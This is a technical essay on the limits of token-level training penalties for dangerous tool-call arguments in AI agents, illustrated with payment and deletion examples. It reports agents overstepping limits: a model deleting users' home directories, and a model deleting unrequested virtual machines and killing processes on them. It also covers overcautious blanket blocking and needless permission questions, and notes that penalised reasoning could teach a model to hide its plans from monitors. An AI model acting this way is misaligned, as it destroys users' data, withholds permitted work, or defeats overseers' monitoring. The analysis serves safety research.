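# Context-dependent danger in tool-call arguments and the limits of token-level penalties

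## Tool calls and penalties on single tokens

An AI agent is a language model that acts by writing text which a program then executes. Each such piece of text, called a tool call, names a tool and gives it arguments, such as a file path, a recipient or an amount of money. A well-formed call can still seriously harm the user, for example by deleting the only copy of a folder or paying an invoice twice. Language models read and write text in short chunks called tokens, and one way to train an agent to avoid such calls is to lower the probability of the tokens in the dangerous argument. But the same argument is often harmless, or exactly what the user needs, when earlier events went differently.

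An agent that does office work for a small building firm might have two tools: `send_payment`, which takes a recipient and an amount, and `delete_path`, which takes a path. When the owner asks for more disk space, the agent copies `/srv/exports/2025` to the archive, checks the copy and deletes the folder. This deletion is correct, but the identical call would destroy a year of records if the copy had failed. Similarly, sending 48,000 to the timber supplier is right if the owner approved an invoice for that sum, but a serious mistake if the invoice was for 4,800 or the agent had already paid it. The deciding fact is the one that separates the good case from the bad one, which in these examples is the state of the copy, the size of the approved invoice or the earlier payment.

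### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text, converts it into tokens and has the model produce more tokens. If the new tokens form a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

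The history is everything in the model's input when it writes the next token. In Codex, it includes a message that lists the folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission. If the user changes those permissions partway through, Codex appends a new message and leaves the old one in place. So authorization reaches the model as ordinary text, in the same stream as the tool results. Once the token count passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which could omit a fact needed to judge a tool call.

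The model writes its part of a step in a fixed layout, such as the harmony format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models. In harmony, the model typically reasons first, in a channel that developers should not show to end users. It then writes a header that names the tool, a marker for JSON (a common notation for structured data), the arguments, and a closing marker. At the closing marker, the program stops sampling and runs the call. For the deletion above, the arguments would be `{"path":"/srv/exports/2025"}`. The program puts the tool's output in a new message right after the call and gives the whole sequence back to the model, including the reasoning that led to the call.

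The model writes an argument the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. At each position t it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This assignment is the policy, π(x | hₜ), where x is a candidate token and hₜ is the history at that position, including whatever part of the call the model has already written. The probability of a call with tokens x₁ to xₙ is then a product:

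π(call) = π(x₁ | h₁) × π(x₂ | h₂) × … × π(xₙ | hₙ)

The probability of a tool call is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so a trainer can in principle suppress the call by making just one of those tokens unlikely.

### How paths and amounts split into tokens

It is often unclear which token a penalty should target, because tokenizers rarely split text where a reader would. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the string "tiktoken is great!" split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The splitting pattern in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.tokenizers._tiktoken* is more relevant to tool calls. It keeps a run of letters together with at most one symbol in front, splits digits into groups of up to three from the left, and groups neighbouring punctuation. The tokenizer may split these pieces further, but it doesn't join them.

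The pattern splits the path in the deletion call into `srv`, `/exports`, `/`, `202` and `5`, with the opening slash attached to the quotation marks before it. A call that deletes the 2024 folder differs by one digit. The call deletes the entire exports folder if the model closes the quotation mark after `/exports` instead of writing another slash, so the dangerous token there is punctuation.

Amounts are worse. The pattern splits 4800 into `480` and `0`, and 48000 into `480` and `00`, so a tenfold overpayment differs from the correct amount only in the token `00`, which also ends 10000 and 25000. *IGC* (2025) reports the same left-to-right grouping in Llama 3.1 8B. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models give every digit its own token, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts one token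 for the number 100 in Llama-3 and three in Gemma and Qwen. With single-digit tokens, 48000 begins with the same four tokens as 4800, and the error is a fifth token, a zero in place of the closing bracket. A list of dangerous tokens compiled for one model family therefore won't carry over to another, and most of the tokens on it will look harmless.

### Three localized penalties

A localized penalty is a training loss that lowers the probability of only the chosen tokens, in this case the tokens of the dangerous argument. It has three main forms. In the notation used here, x is the unwanted token, h is the history before it, and p is π(x | h).

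**The unlikelihood loss** is the most direct:

L = −log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss is zero when the model gives an unwanted token a probability p of 0, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a much milder problem than dangerous tool calls, the tendency of language models at the time to repeat themselves. When the baseline model always picked the likeliest next token, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The paper added the new loss, with a weight α, to the ordinary loss that raises the probability of the correct next token, and treated tokens that had already appeared in the preceding text as unwanted. In a second version, the model wrote continuations and the loss penalized tokens that belonged to repeated sequences.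 So even in its original form, the loss penalized a token because of the text that came before it.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, generalized the method in the same year by scaling the penalty separately for each unwanted token. On one dialogue dataset, their loss cut copying from the context by 69% and repetition within a reply by 89%, and the model predicted human text about as well as before. They also applied the loss to replies that contradict the conversation so far. This is similar to the tool-call problem, since "I have two dogs" is wrong only after something like "I've never owned a pet". But they penalized every token in the contradictory reply, including "I" and "have".

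**A masked negative advantage** comes from reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task and the trainer rewards the outcome. The advantage A measures how much better a run did than comparable runs. In GRPO, a common method that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) sets out, the trainer samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. Every token of a failed answer then gets the same negative A. *TTPO* (2026) gives the version with a mask:

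L = −(A / T) × Σₜ m(t) log π(xₜ | hₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the run, and m(t) is 1 for tokens that should take the penalty and 0 for the others. For the overpayment, m(t) is 1 on `00` and 0 everywhere else. If the run has 3,000 tokens and the mask keeps one, dividing by T gives that token only 1/3,000 of the advantage, while dividing by the number of selected tokens gives it the full advantage.

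**A restricted preference loss** compares two calls written after the same history, a preferred one and a rejected one. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap in probability between two answers, relative to a frozen copy of itself. Let π₀ be the frozen copy and r(xₜ) = log π(xₜ | hₜ) − log π₀(xₜ | hₜ). Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the tokens of the preferred and the rejected call that have no counterpart in the other. Then

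L = −log σ(β × [Σ r(xₜ) over D⁺ − Σ r(xₜ) over D⁻])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength.

Plain DPO sums over all tokens, but its penalty is already partly restricted. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that identical tokens before the first difference cancel exactly, because they follow identical histories. Later tokens don't cancel, even when they are identical, because their histories differ. For example, if one call contains `480` followed by `0` and the other contains `480` followed by `00`, plain DPO lowers the probability of the closing bracket after `00`, although nothing is wrong with that bracket.

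Published versions vary in what they restrict. *IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) masks only the rejected answer and keeps every token of the preferred one. It follows from the formula that the loss then raises the probability of the opening the two calls share, because nothing on the rejected side offsets it. In the payment example, the agent would become more likely to call `send_payment` at all after that history. Softer variants use weights instead of a mask. *RLHF-V* (2023) gives corrected segments extra weight, while *GAW-PO* (2026) can lower a rejected token's weight but never raises it above DPO's. Preference pairs for tool calls are easy to make. *When2Call* (2025), for example, builds some of its rejected calls by putting incorrect values into the arguments of a correct call.

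The three losses differ greatly in how hard they push down a token that is already rare, as ruinous arguments usually are. In the gradient that Welleck and colleagues derive, the penalty's downward push on the token's raw score (the number from which the model computes its probability) is α times p, which is close to zero at p = 0.001. Under a negative advantage, the push is proportional to 1 − p, so it is near its maximum for such a rare token. That loss also has no lower bound, and GRPO normally clips the update to limit this kind of problem. However, an agent that learns from its own runs will write such a token only once in a thousand tries. The preference loss falls between the two. At the first differing token, it raises the preferred token's raw score and lowers the rejected token's, leaving all others unchanged, and its push weakens as the gap between the two calls widens.

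### Why penalize so few tokens

The argument for localizing penalties is that a failed run can consist mostly of correct actions. Suppose the office agent reads forty emails, matches invoices to orders, makes nineteen correct payments and then sends 48,000 instead of 4,800. If the trainer marks the run as a failure and spreads the penalty evenly across its tokens, nearly all of the penalty falls on correct actions. The agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat them, and the `00` that caused the error is penalized no more than a comma.

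Measurements suggest that penalties do fall on correct steps in practice. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) estimated how many of the penalized intermediate steps were correct in search agents under standard GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% were likely correct, judged indirectly by whether all the documents a step retrieved also appeared in successful runs. Even if this proxy overcounts correct steps, they received a large share of the penalty. Code shows the same pattern. *Focused-DPO* (2025) finds that a program's correctness depends heavily on a few error-prone points and hardly at all on the text before and after them, and *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) objects that DPO penalizes the correct code after an error along with the error.

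GRPO partly offsets the penalty on good tokens in failed runs, because successful runs of the same task raise the probability of those tokens again. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) notes that this cancellation disappears when the trainer samples only one run per task. It also seems weak for rare disasters, where the successful runs may not contain the same steps. A blanket penalty doesn't reliably remove the bad action either. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a risky action has a negative expected advantage in GRPO, but also shows that some flawed actions survive training. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers sometimes lowered the probability of right ones, and got better results in mathematics by reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible.

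Head-to-head comparisons also favour localizing. Wu and colleagues trained code models with plain DPO and with their masked version. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the average score over several coding benchmarks stayed at 45.5 after plain DPO and rose to 48.8 after the masked loss. On CodeQwen1.5-7B, plain DPO lowered the score from 49.3 to 47.0, while the masked loss raised it to 52.5. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on dialogue with autistic children, where a model should not affirm a child's mistake. They gave more weight to the tokens in the rejected reply that differed from the preferred reply, and less to the shared tokens. On a Llama model, a human expert judged 89.01% of the replies free of such flattery, against 79.67% with plain DPO. However, these averages over whole benchmarks can miss cases where the model has stopped using a token that was right in context.

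The usual objection to penalizing single tokens, that nobody knows which ones to blame, is fair for mathematical reasoning but weaker for tool calls. In mathematical reasoning, the automatic rules for choosing tokens disagree. *FlashREINFORCE* keeps the tokens of a failed run at which the model was most uncertain, while *TTPO* favours unlikely tokens written where the model was otherwise confident. When Lai and colleagues checked a method that selects low-confidence tokens, only about 60% of its selection overlapped with the flattering tokens. In a tool call, the program records what it executed. The record of the overpayment contains the amount, so the trainer can put the mask on exactly the right token. A ruinous call may turn up once in thousands of runs, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from each one.

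All of this concerns where in the text the penalty goes. Whether the agent ends up avoiding the payment only when it should is a separate matter, on which three claims are easy to confuse:

- A penalty that depends on the token alone cannot express a danger that depends on context, because it treats `00` the same way after an approved invoice for 48,000 as after one for 4,800.
- A penalty applied after a given history can express such a danger but may not teach it, because the update changes weights that the model also uses after other histories.
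- No training loss can teach a distinction that the model's input does not contain.

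## Deciding when an argument is dangerous

Before anyone can penalize a dangerous argument, they need a label for each call, safe or unsafe. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HazardAuditor*, trained a guard model, which is a separate model that reads the log of an agent's run and judges whether the run was safe. In their account, the safety of a call depends on its arguments, its authorization, the interaction so far and its effects on the environment. As a function, the label is

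y = f(c, h, u, e)

where c is the call with its arguments, h is the history, u is what the user has authorized, and e is the state of the environment when the program executes the call. The label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

Both u and e overlap with h, because the history includes the owner's instructions and the tool results. They are still separate variables because the history can be out of date. The owner may have withdrawn a permission by phone, or another program may have changed the folder since the agent last listed it. Someone who labels the run afterwards from complete records can account for such changes. The model has only h, and a deciding fact missing from h is a hidden fact.

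A transfer limit makes a good example. Suppose the owner lets the agent send $1,000 a day. The agent sends $900 to the plumber in the morning and writes the same call again in the afternoon. If s is the total already sent that day and a is the new amount, then

y = 1 if s + a > 1,000, and y = 0 otherwise

The first transfer brings the total to $900 and is safe. The second brings it to $1,800 and is unsafe, although the two calls use exactly the same tokens. Checking whether the agent has already written this call isn't enough either. If the bank rejected the morning transfer, the total is still $0 and the afternoon call is a legitimate retry. If the owner raised the limit to $2,000 at noon, both transfers are safe.

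The table below does the same for a path, a recipient and an amount. The call stays the same across each row, and each cell changes one fact while leaving the facts in the other columns at their safe values.

| Argument | Earlier steps | User authorization | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path: delete `/srv/exports/2025` | Safe: the agent copied the folder to the archive and checked the copy. Unsafe: the copy stopped halfway. | Safe: the owner asked the agent to clear the exports up to 2025. Unsafe: the owner asked for those up to 2024. | Safe: nobody has touched the folder since the copy. Unsafe: the bookkeeper has saved new files there since. |
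| Recipient: pay the account saved as "timber supplier" | Safe: the agent compared the account with the contract and they matched. Unsafe: they did not match. | Safe: the owner approved the invoice. Unsafe: the owner has put this supplier on hold. | Safe: the saved account still belongs to the supplier. Unsafe: a fraudster has replaced the number since the agent's check. |
| Amount: send $900 | Safe: the agent has sent nothing today. Unsafe: it has already sent $900. | Safe: the daily limit is $1,000. Unsafe: the owner has cut it to $500. | Safe: the account holds $5,000. Unsafe: it holds $1,000, and $600 in wages goes out tonight. |

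A labeller can usually mark a call unsafe after finding one unsafe fact, but has to check every column before marking it safe. Safe labels therefore take more work, and a labeller who skips a column will tend to mark dangerous calls safe. The columns also interact. The bookkeeper's new files would normally make the deletion unsafe, but it is fine if the owner knows about them and wants them gone.

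Authorization also varies between deployments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow a confirmation policy that developers can write in a message that precedes the user's. A $900 transfer might need the owner's confirmation at one firm but not at another, so a dataset of labelled calls has to store the policy with each call.

### The error of rules without context

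A context-free rule depends on the argument alone. Suppose an argument occurs in many calls, and a share q of those calls is unsafe. The rule has to treat them all alike. If it allows them, it is wrong about the unsafe ones, which are a share q. If it blocks them, it is wrong about the safe ones, a share 1 − q. It could also block at random with probability b, much as a model might write an argument with the same fixed probability everywhere. Its expected error is then

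b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q

This error rate is a weighted average of 1 − q and q, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Every context-free rule therefore misclassifies at least a fraction min(q, 1 − q) of the argument's uses.

If the office agent attempts the $900 transfer exactly twice a day, q is one half. Any rule based on the amount alone is then wrong half the time, while a rule based on s + a is never wrong. The same proof covers rules that use part of the context. Sort the calls into groups that the rule cannot tell apart, let w be a group's share of all calls and q the unsafe share within it, and the error is at least

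Σ w × min(q, 1 − q)

summed over the groups. Extra information splits the groups further, which can lower this sum but never raise it.

The bound is weak when nearly all uses of an argument are safe or nearly all are unsafe. Deleting `/`, the file system root, is almost never right, so penalizing that argument everywhere does little harm. By contrast, perhaps 1% of deletions of an exports folder are unsafe. A rule that allows them all errs only 1% of the time, but each error destroys a year of records. The error rate is the wrong measure here because wrongly allowing a deletion does far more harm than wrongly blocking one.

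Let M be the cost of executing an unsafe call and B the cost of blocking a safe one. Allowing every call costs qM per use on average, and blocking every call costs (1 − q)B, so the cost of a context-free rule is at least

min(qM, (1 − q)B)

Blocking is cheaper whenever q is greater than B / (B + M). If the lost records cost the firm $50,000 (M) and a wrongly blocked deletion costs $20 of the owner's time (B), blocking is cheaper once more than about one use in 2,500 is unsafe. At q = 1%, allowing costs $500 per use and blocking costs $19.80, so the best context-free rule is to block every deletion, even though this is the wrong decision 99 times out of 100. Context-free avoidance can therefore arise without any carelessness, because it is the cheapest policy for an agent that faces realistic costs and considers only the argument. A rule with full context could save at most $19.80 more per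 use, which limits how much it is worth spending to teach one.

The agent could also ask the owner each time. If a question costs $1 and the owner always answers correctly, asking beats both of the other options. This makes it a serious alternative to training the agent to tell the cases apart, but owners won't tolerate constant questions for long, and someone who has approved ninety-nine harmless deletions may well approve a harmful one next. OpenAI also treats needless questions as a failure. In one of its evaluations, it tests for agents that ask for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires a question, and classes this as a way of avoiding the task.

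An argument's share q depends on which calls the agent writes. Training changes which calls it writes, so a value of q from old logs can be badly wrong for the trained model.

### A home directory and three virtual machines

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had deleted files without being asked. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects some of these reports. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when the model ran "destructive integration tests". Such tests are routine on a test database, so the danger in his case came from running them on a production one.

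On a Mac or Linux machine, `$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that commands can refer to, and it normally stands for the folder with all of a user's personal files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, the model tried to redefine HOME as a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This mostly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox to confine the agent's commands and no auto review, an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions.

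The same argument can be harmless or destructive depending on the session it runs in. In an example that is not from the actual runs, an agent writes `export HOME=/tmp/build` and later `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If both commands run in the same session, the second deletes a temporary folder. If the program starts a new session for each command, the new value of HOME is lost, and the second command deletes the user's files.

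OpenAI's first response dealt mostly with the software around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as promising a new developer message, more guidance towards safer permission modes and more safeguards in the program that runs the model. He also said such incidents were extremely rare. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that a full post-mortem would follow within days.

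The accounts of what OpenAI then changed are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on the news site The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before executing it, and that OpenAI closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* cites no source, but lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary cleanup, stricter checks on high-risk deletions and additional reinforcement learning for safety. It doesn't explain what that training rewarded or penalized. The case is weak evidence about the effect of any kind of training, since the checks alone could have stopped the deletions.

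A sandbox would probably have prevented most of the damage. Vaughan found no reports of deletion among users who ran Codex with its sandbox or with approval prompts. But permission to write somewhere doesn't make every write there safe. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes default settings that let commands change files in the project folder but not use the network. It acknowledges that an agent could still plant malicious code in a package inside that folder, and that the user's editor might later run that code outside the sandbox. A sandbox therefore supplies part of u, the authorization, but doesn't determine the rest of the label.

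In the second case, the model understood what its commands would do but lacked permission. The system card reproduces a summary by OpenAI's automated monitor of one run inside the company. A user had authorized deleting remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find those names in one namespace, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped only after the user objected.

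Deleting machine 6 would have been fine if the user had named it. The names were in the history, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. OpenAI attributes this kind of misbehaviour to overeagerness and to a habit of treating anything the user hasn't explicitly prohibited as allowed. It reports that such misbehaviour is rare but more common than in GPT-5.5, the previous model.

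That habit is also a problem for whoever writes the labels. Users mention only a fraction of what an agent may touch, so u needs a default for everything else. A default of permission would count cleaning up machines 5, 6 and 7 as safe, while a default of prohibition would count almost every run as unsafe, because hardly any user lists the temporary files an agent will create and remove. Letting the default depend on the call seems more workable. For irreversible actions, only targets that the user named or clearly described would count as authorized. For other actions, the agent could do what the task requires.

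### When the error lies in an earlier command

When a model overpays, the program's record of the executed call shows the trainer exactly which token to penalize. The record is less helpful when a model deletes the home directory. It shows `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which would have been correct if the redefinition of HOME had taken effect. Arguably the mistake came several commands earlier, when the model picked HOME as the name for a temporary directory.

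Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar accident with a different model. The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clean up temporary folders after his agents. Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script's safeguards would recognize the home directory as a dangerous target, and they did. But the cleanup step after the test used the same variable name as the test, so it deleted the home directory. The harmful token was an ordinary variable name, which no list of dangerous arguments would contain.

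One way to divide the blame among steps is by how much each one raised the risk. Let V(h) be the probability that the run ends in disaster if the agent carries on from history h. The blame for a step is V after the step minus V before it, and over a disastrous run these differences add up to 1 minus the initial value of V. Suppose the risk is 0.1% at first, 5% once the agent has redefined HOME, and 100% once it has deleted the real home directory. The blame is 0.049 for the redefinition and 0.95 for the deletion.

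Training only on the failed runs penalizes the deletion, but including the harmless runs shifts the penalty to the redefinition. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent redefines HOME and later writes the same deletion command. In 50 of them, the command hits the real home directory and the risk rises from 5% to 100%, so the deletion gets 0.95 of blame each time, or 47.5 in total. In the other 950, it removes a temporary folder and the risk drops from 5% to zero, so the deletion gets 0.05 of credit each time, also 47.5 in total. The blame and credit cancel out. The redefinition gets 0.049 of blame in all 1,000 runs, with no credit to offset it.

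The cancellation depends on the agent writing the same deletion every time. If it sometimes checks the target first, those runs end well, and an unchecked deletion looks bad by comparison. It makes sense to work on both steps, as the reported fixes for Codex do. The instruction about system variables addresses the redefinition, and the check on the target addresses the deletion. The main drawback of measuring blame this way is that estimating V takes many reruns from the same point, which is practical only in a simulated environment.

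The virtual machine case is harder. The executed calls contained the names of machines 5, 6 and 7, but penalizing those names would mainly make the agent worse at deleting these machines when a user asks. The error was the decision to substitute other machines after the search failed, which the model wrote down only in its reasoning, if at all. Penalizing that reasoning is risky because it could teach the model to leave out the plan and still carry it out. Explicit plans help monitors catch destructive actions. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught them more easily in Sol than in GPT-5.5, because Sol describes its planned deletions more explicitly. A restricted preference loss looks like a better fit. It would compare two calls after the failed search, treating the deletion of machine 5 as the rejected call and a search of the other namespaces as the preferred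 one.

### Labelling rules

The label depends on what "unsafe" means in a given case. Published rules differ on this, and the differences matter for a penalty. Feng and colleagues label a run by what the agent attempted. A run is unsafe if and only if at least one tool call or other output from the agent is an unauthorized action toward the safety-relevant objective of the test case. If an agent reads a malicious instruction to send out passwords, the run is safe if it refuses and unsafe if it makes the call, even if the call fails. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a broader wording that also counts harmful actions. When a user authorizes something harmful without realizing it, only the broader wording makes the run unsafe.

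OpenAI's monitor uses a different test. It counts an action as serious misbehaviour if a reasonable user would probably not have expected it and would strongly object to it. Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval and disabling monitoring systems. In a separate evaluation of destructive actions, OpenAI looks at the damage instead. Testers plant changes in the workspace that appear to be the user's, give the agent a normal coding task, and check whether it overwrote the changes.

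Applied to four cases, the rules give different labels:

| Case | Unauthorized attempt | User would object | Damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakenly deletes the home directory | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The agent tries to delete machine 6, and the sandbox stops it | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| The agent deletes machine 6 without permission, but it was empty | Unsafe | Probably unsafe | Safe |
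| The owner orders the deletion of an archived folder, and neither the owner nor the agent can tell that the copy is corrupt | Safe | Probably safe | Unsafe |

For a localized penalty, the rule about unauthorized attempts seems the best starting point, because it identifies a particular call and the label doesn't depend on luck. The rule about damage misses unauthorized attempts that happen to do no harm. In the last case it also penalizes the agent for a hidden fact, and enough labels like that will make the agent more cautious without making it better at telling dangerous calls from safe ones. However, a label based on damage is easy to produce and hard to dispute, because a program can compare the files before and after. It also catches harm that the user unwittingly authorized, which matters if the aim is to protect the user and not only to judge the agent.

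Labels based on damage also need to be paired with a measure of task completion, because an agent that never changes a file does no damage. OpenAI reports two scores for this reason. Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoiding overwrites alone. Both models scored 0.44 on avoiding overwrites and also completing the task correctly. An agent that avoids risky arguments regardless of context could get a perfect score on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

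Nobody can label millions of calls by hand, so the labels will often come from a guard model. Feng and colleagues tested guard models on 100 safe and 100 unsafe runs from each of four agents, so a guard that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. LlamaGuard3-8B, a general-purpose guard model, scored between 52% and 64%, even though it saw the entire run. Their own guard scored between 86.5% and 95.5%. They built the test with the same infrastructure that produced training data for their guard and labelled the runs by their own rule, so the scores mainly measure how well a guard can learn that rule.

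Even these scores are too low for assigning penalties automatically, because far fewer than half of real runs are unsafe. The guard was right on 94% of the runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose it catches 94% of unsafe runs, clears 94% of safe ones, and one run in 1,000 is unsafe. Out of 100,000 runs, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 5,994. More than 98% of the penalties would fall on safe runs, presumably most of them for calls that only looked risky. A trainer who uses such a guard should have a person confirm each flagged call, or confirm it by checking the environment, before penalizing it.

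## How a penalty in one context spreads to others

A trainer could object that the penalties described above shouldn't cause context-free avoidance, because the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − π(x | h)), depends on the history h. If the trainer applies the loss only after histories in which the copy failed, it is small whenever the agent avoids the deletion after those histories, regardless of what the agent does after a good copy.

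The objection is right that a model can reach the lowest possible loss by never deleting the folder after a failed copy and always deleting it after a good one. But a model that never deletes the folder at all reaches the same loss, because the penalized data contain no safe deletions. Training changes weights that the model also uses after a good copy, so which of these two models it produces depends on how each update moves those weights.

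### A toy model with one token

Suppose the model chooses between one dangerous token and one alternative. The alternative's raw score, or logit, stays at 0. The dangerous token's logit z and probability p after a history h are

z(h) = w · φ(h)

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(h)))

Here φ(h) is a feature vector, the network's internal summary of the history, and w is a vector of weights. Training adjusts w but leaves the features fixed. Each feature vector has length 1, so the inner product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them.

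Let u be an unsafe history and s a safe one. The trainer applies the unlikelihood loss only at u. Its derivative with respect to z(u) is p(u), so a training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw = −η p(u) φ(u)

and the two logits by

Δz(u) = −η p(u)

Δz(s) = −η p(u) × c, where c = φ(s) · φ(u)

At each training step, the safe logit changes by a fraction c of the change in the unsafe logit. Because c is the same at every step, the total changes over the training run have the same ratio.

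The history where the copy succeeded and the one where it failed share their instructions, the folder and nearly all earlier calls, and may differ in a single line of tool output, so c is plausibly high. Suppose c = 0.9 and both probabilities start at 0.5 (logits of 0). If training pushes the unsafe logit to −4, the unsafe probability falls to 0.018. The safe logit falls to −3.6, and the safe probability to 0.027. The average of the two logits has dropped by 3.8, but the difference between them has grown by only 0.4. Training has mostly made the agent reluctant to delete the folder in both cases and has done little to help it distinguish them.

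The outcome depends heavily on c:

| Cosine c | Safe logit after training | Safe probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −3.96 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | −3.6 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.119 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The same penalty also harms an agent that already distinguishes the cases. If the safe logit starts at 3, the agent makes the correct deletion 95% of the time. The penalty lowers that logit to −0.6 and the rate of correct deletions to 35%.

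Stopping early doesn't help much. If both logits again start at 0 and training stops when the unsafe probability reaches 0.1, the safe probability has fallen to 0.12. Switching to another loss doesn't change c either if that loss is computed only from the unsafe logit, because any such loss moves w along φ(u). In this model, a masked negative advantage and a restricted preference loss therefore differ only in how far they move w. If a negative advantage keeps being applied until the unsafe logit reaches −10, the safe logit falls to −9, and the agent makes the correct deletion about once in 8,000 times.

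Some weights do solve the problem. With c = 0.9, a change in w of length 9.2 would put the unsafe logit at −4 and leave the safe one at 0. The penalty can't produce that change because it only moves w along φ(u), where a change of length 4 is enough to bring the unsafe logit to −4.

### A preference that ignores context completely

In the limiting case, c is 1 for every pair of histories. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, deliberately trained a preference of this kind. They froze the model and learned one number for each token in the vocabulary, which they added to that token's logit at every step of every answer. They estimated the numbers from how often answers containing the token were correct, correcting for how likely the token was in the first place.

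On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.30% to 33.14%. Gains on two other benchmarks were within the margin of error. The learned numbers made mathematical delimiters, tidy layout and a marker for stopping more likely, and made the model less likely to restate the question. So a preference that doesn't depend on context can still raise an average score. If a benchmark score improves after dangerous tokens are penalized, that doesn't show that the agent has learned when they are dangerous.

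Cohen and colleagues also prove when such a fixed preference is as good as any other correction. The ideal correction to the logits must be the same after every history, apart from a constant added to all tokens. This condition is plausible for layout and stopping, but it fails for a dangerous argument, whose logit should fall after a failed copy but not after a successful one. Their guarantee for cases that don't fully meet the condition covers only small deviations. With a right-or-wrong reward and answers of 2,048 tokens, it no longer ensures any improvement once the ideal correction can differ from the fixed one by more than about 0.016, measured over the whole vocabulary.

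A second experiment rewarded short answers. Careful settings cut the Llama model's average answer from 941 tokens to 864. Stronger settings made the model stop too early and lose accuracy. According to the paper, a fixed preference can suppress necessary steps along with padding, which is a harmless example of context-free avoidance. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a small set of added weights, which can respond to context, reduced the average to 466 tokens.

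### What frozen features leave out

In a real model, training changes the features as well as the final weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a general version of the toy result. For a small step at history u, the change in the log-probabilities after history s is approximately

−η × A(s) × K(s, u) × G(u)

G is the loss's push on the logits at u. K measures how much the logits after the two histories depend on the same weights, across the whole network. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. In the toy model, G is p(u), K is the cosine c, and A is 1 − p(s).

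K plays the role of the cosine here, but it may not match human judgments of similarity. When Ren and Sutherland measured how training on one answer influenced others, all the answers written by ChatGPT counted as very similar to each other, regardless of meaning. If surface features matter this much, a single line reporting a failed copy may do little to distinguish two long histories.

The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, but K can also change during training. In principle, the network could learn to represent the state of the copy more distinctly, which would lower K and protect the safe deletion. A penalty applied only after failed copies does not encourage this, but training on matched pairs (histories that differ only in the deciding fact) would.

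A capable agent may start with features that distinguish safe from dangerous contexts better than the toy model assumes. If it has just written in its reasoning that the copy stopped halfway, its features at the argument are probably very different from those after a successful copy. But an agent that noticed the failure would rarely delete the folder. Most penalized calls come from runs in which the agent overlooked the failure, and its features in those runs should be similar to those in a safe run. The spread is therefore likely to be worst for the mistakes that lead to a penalty.

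### Evidence that updates spread

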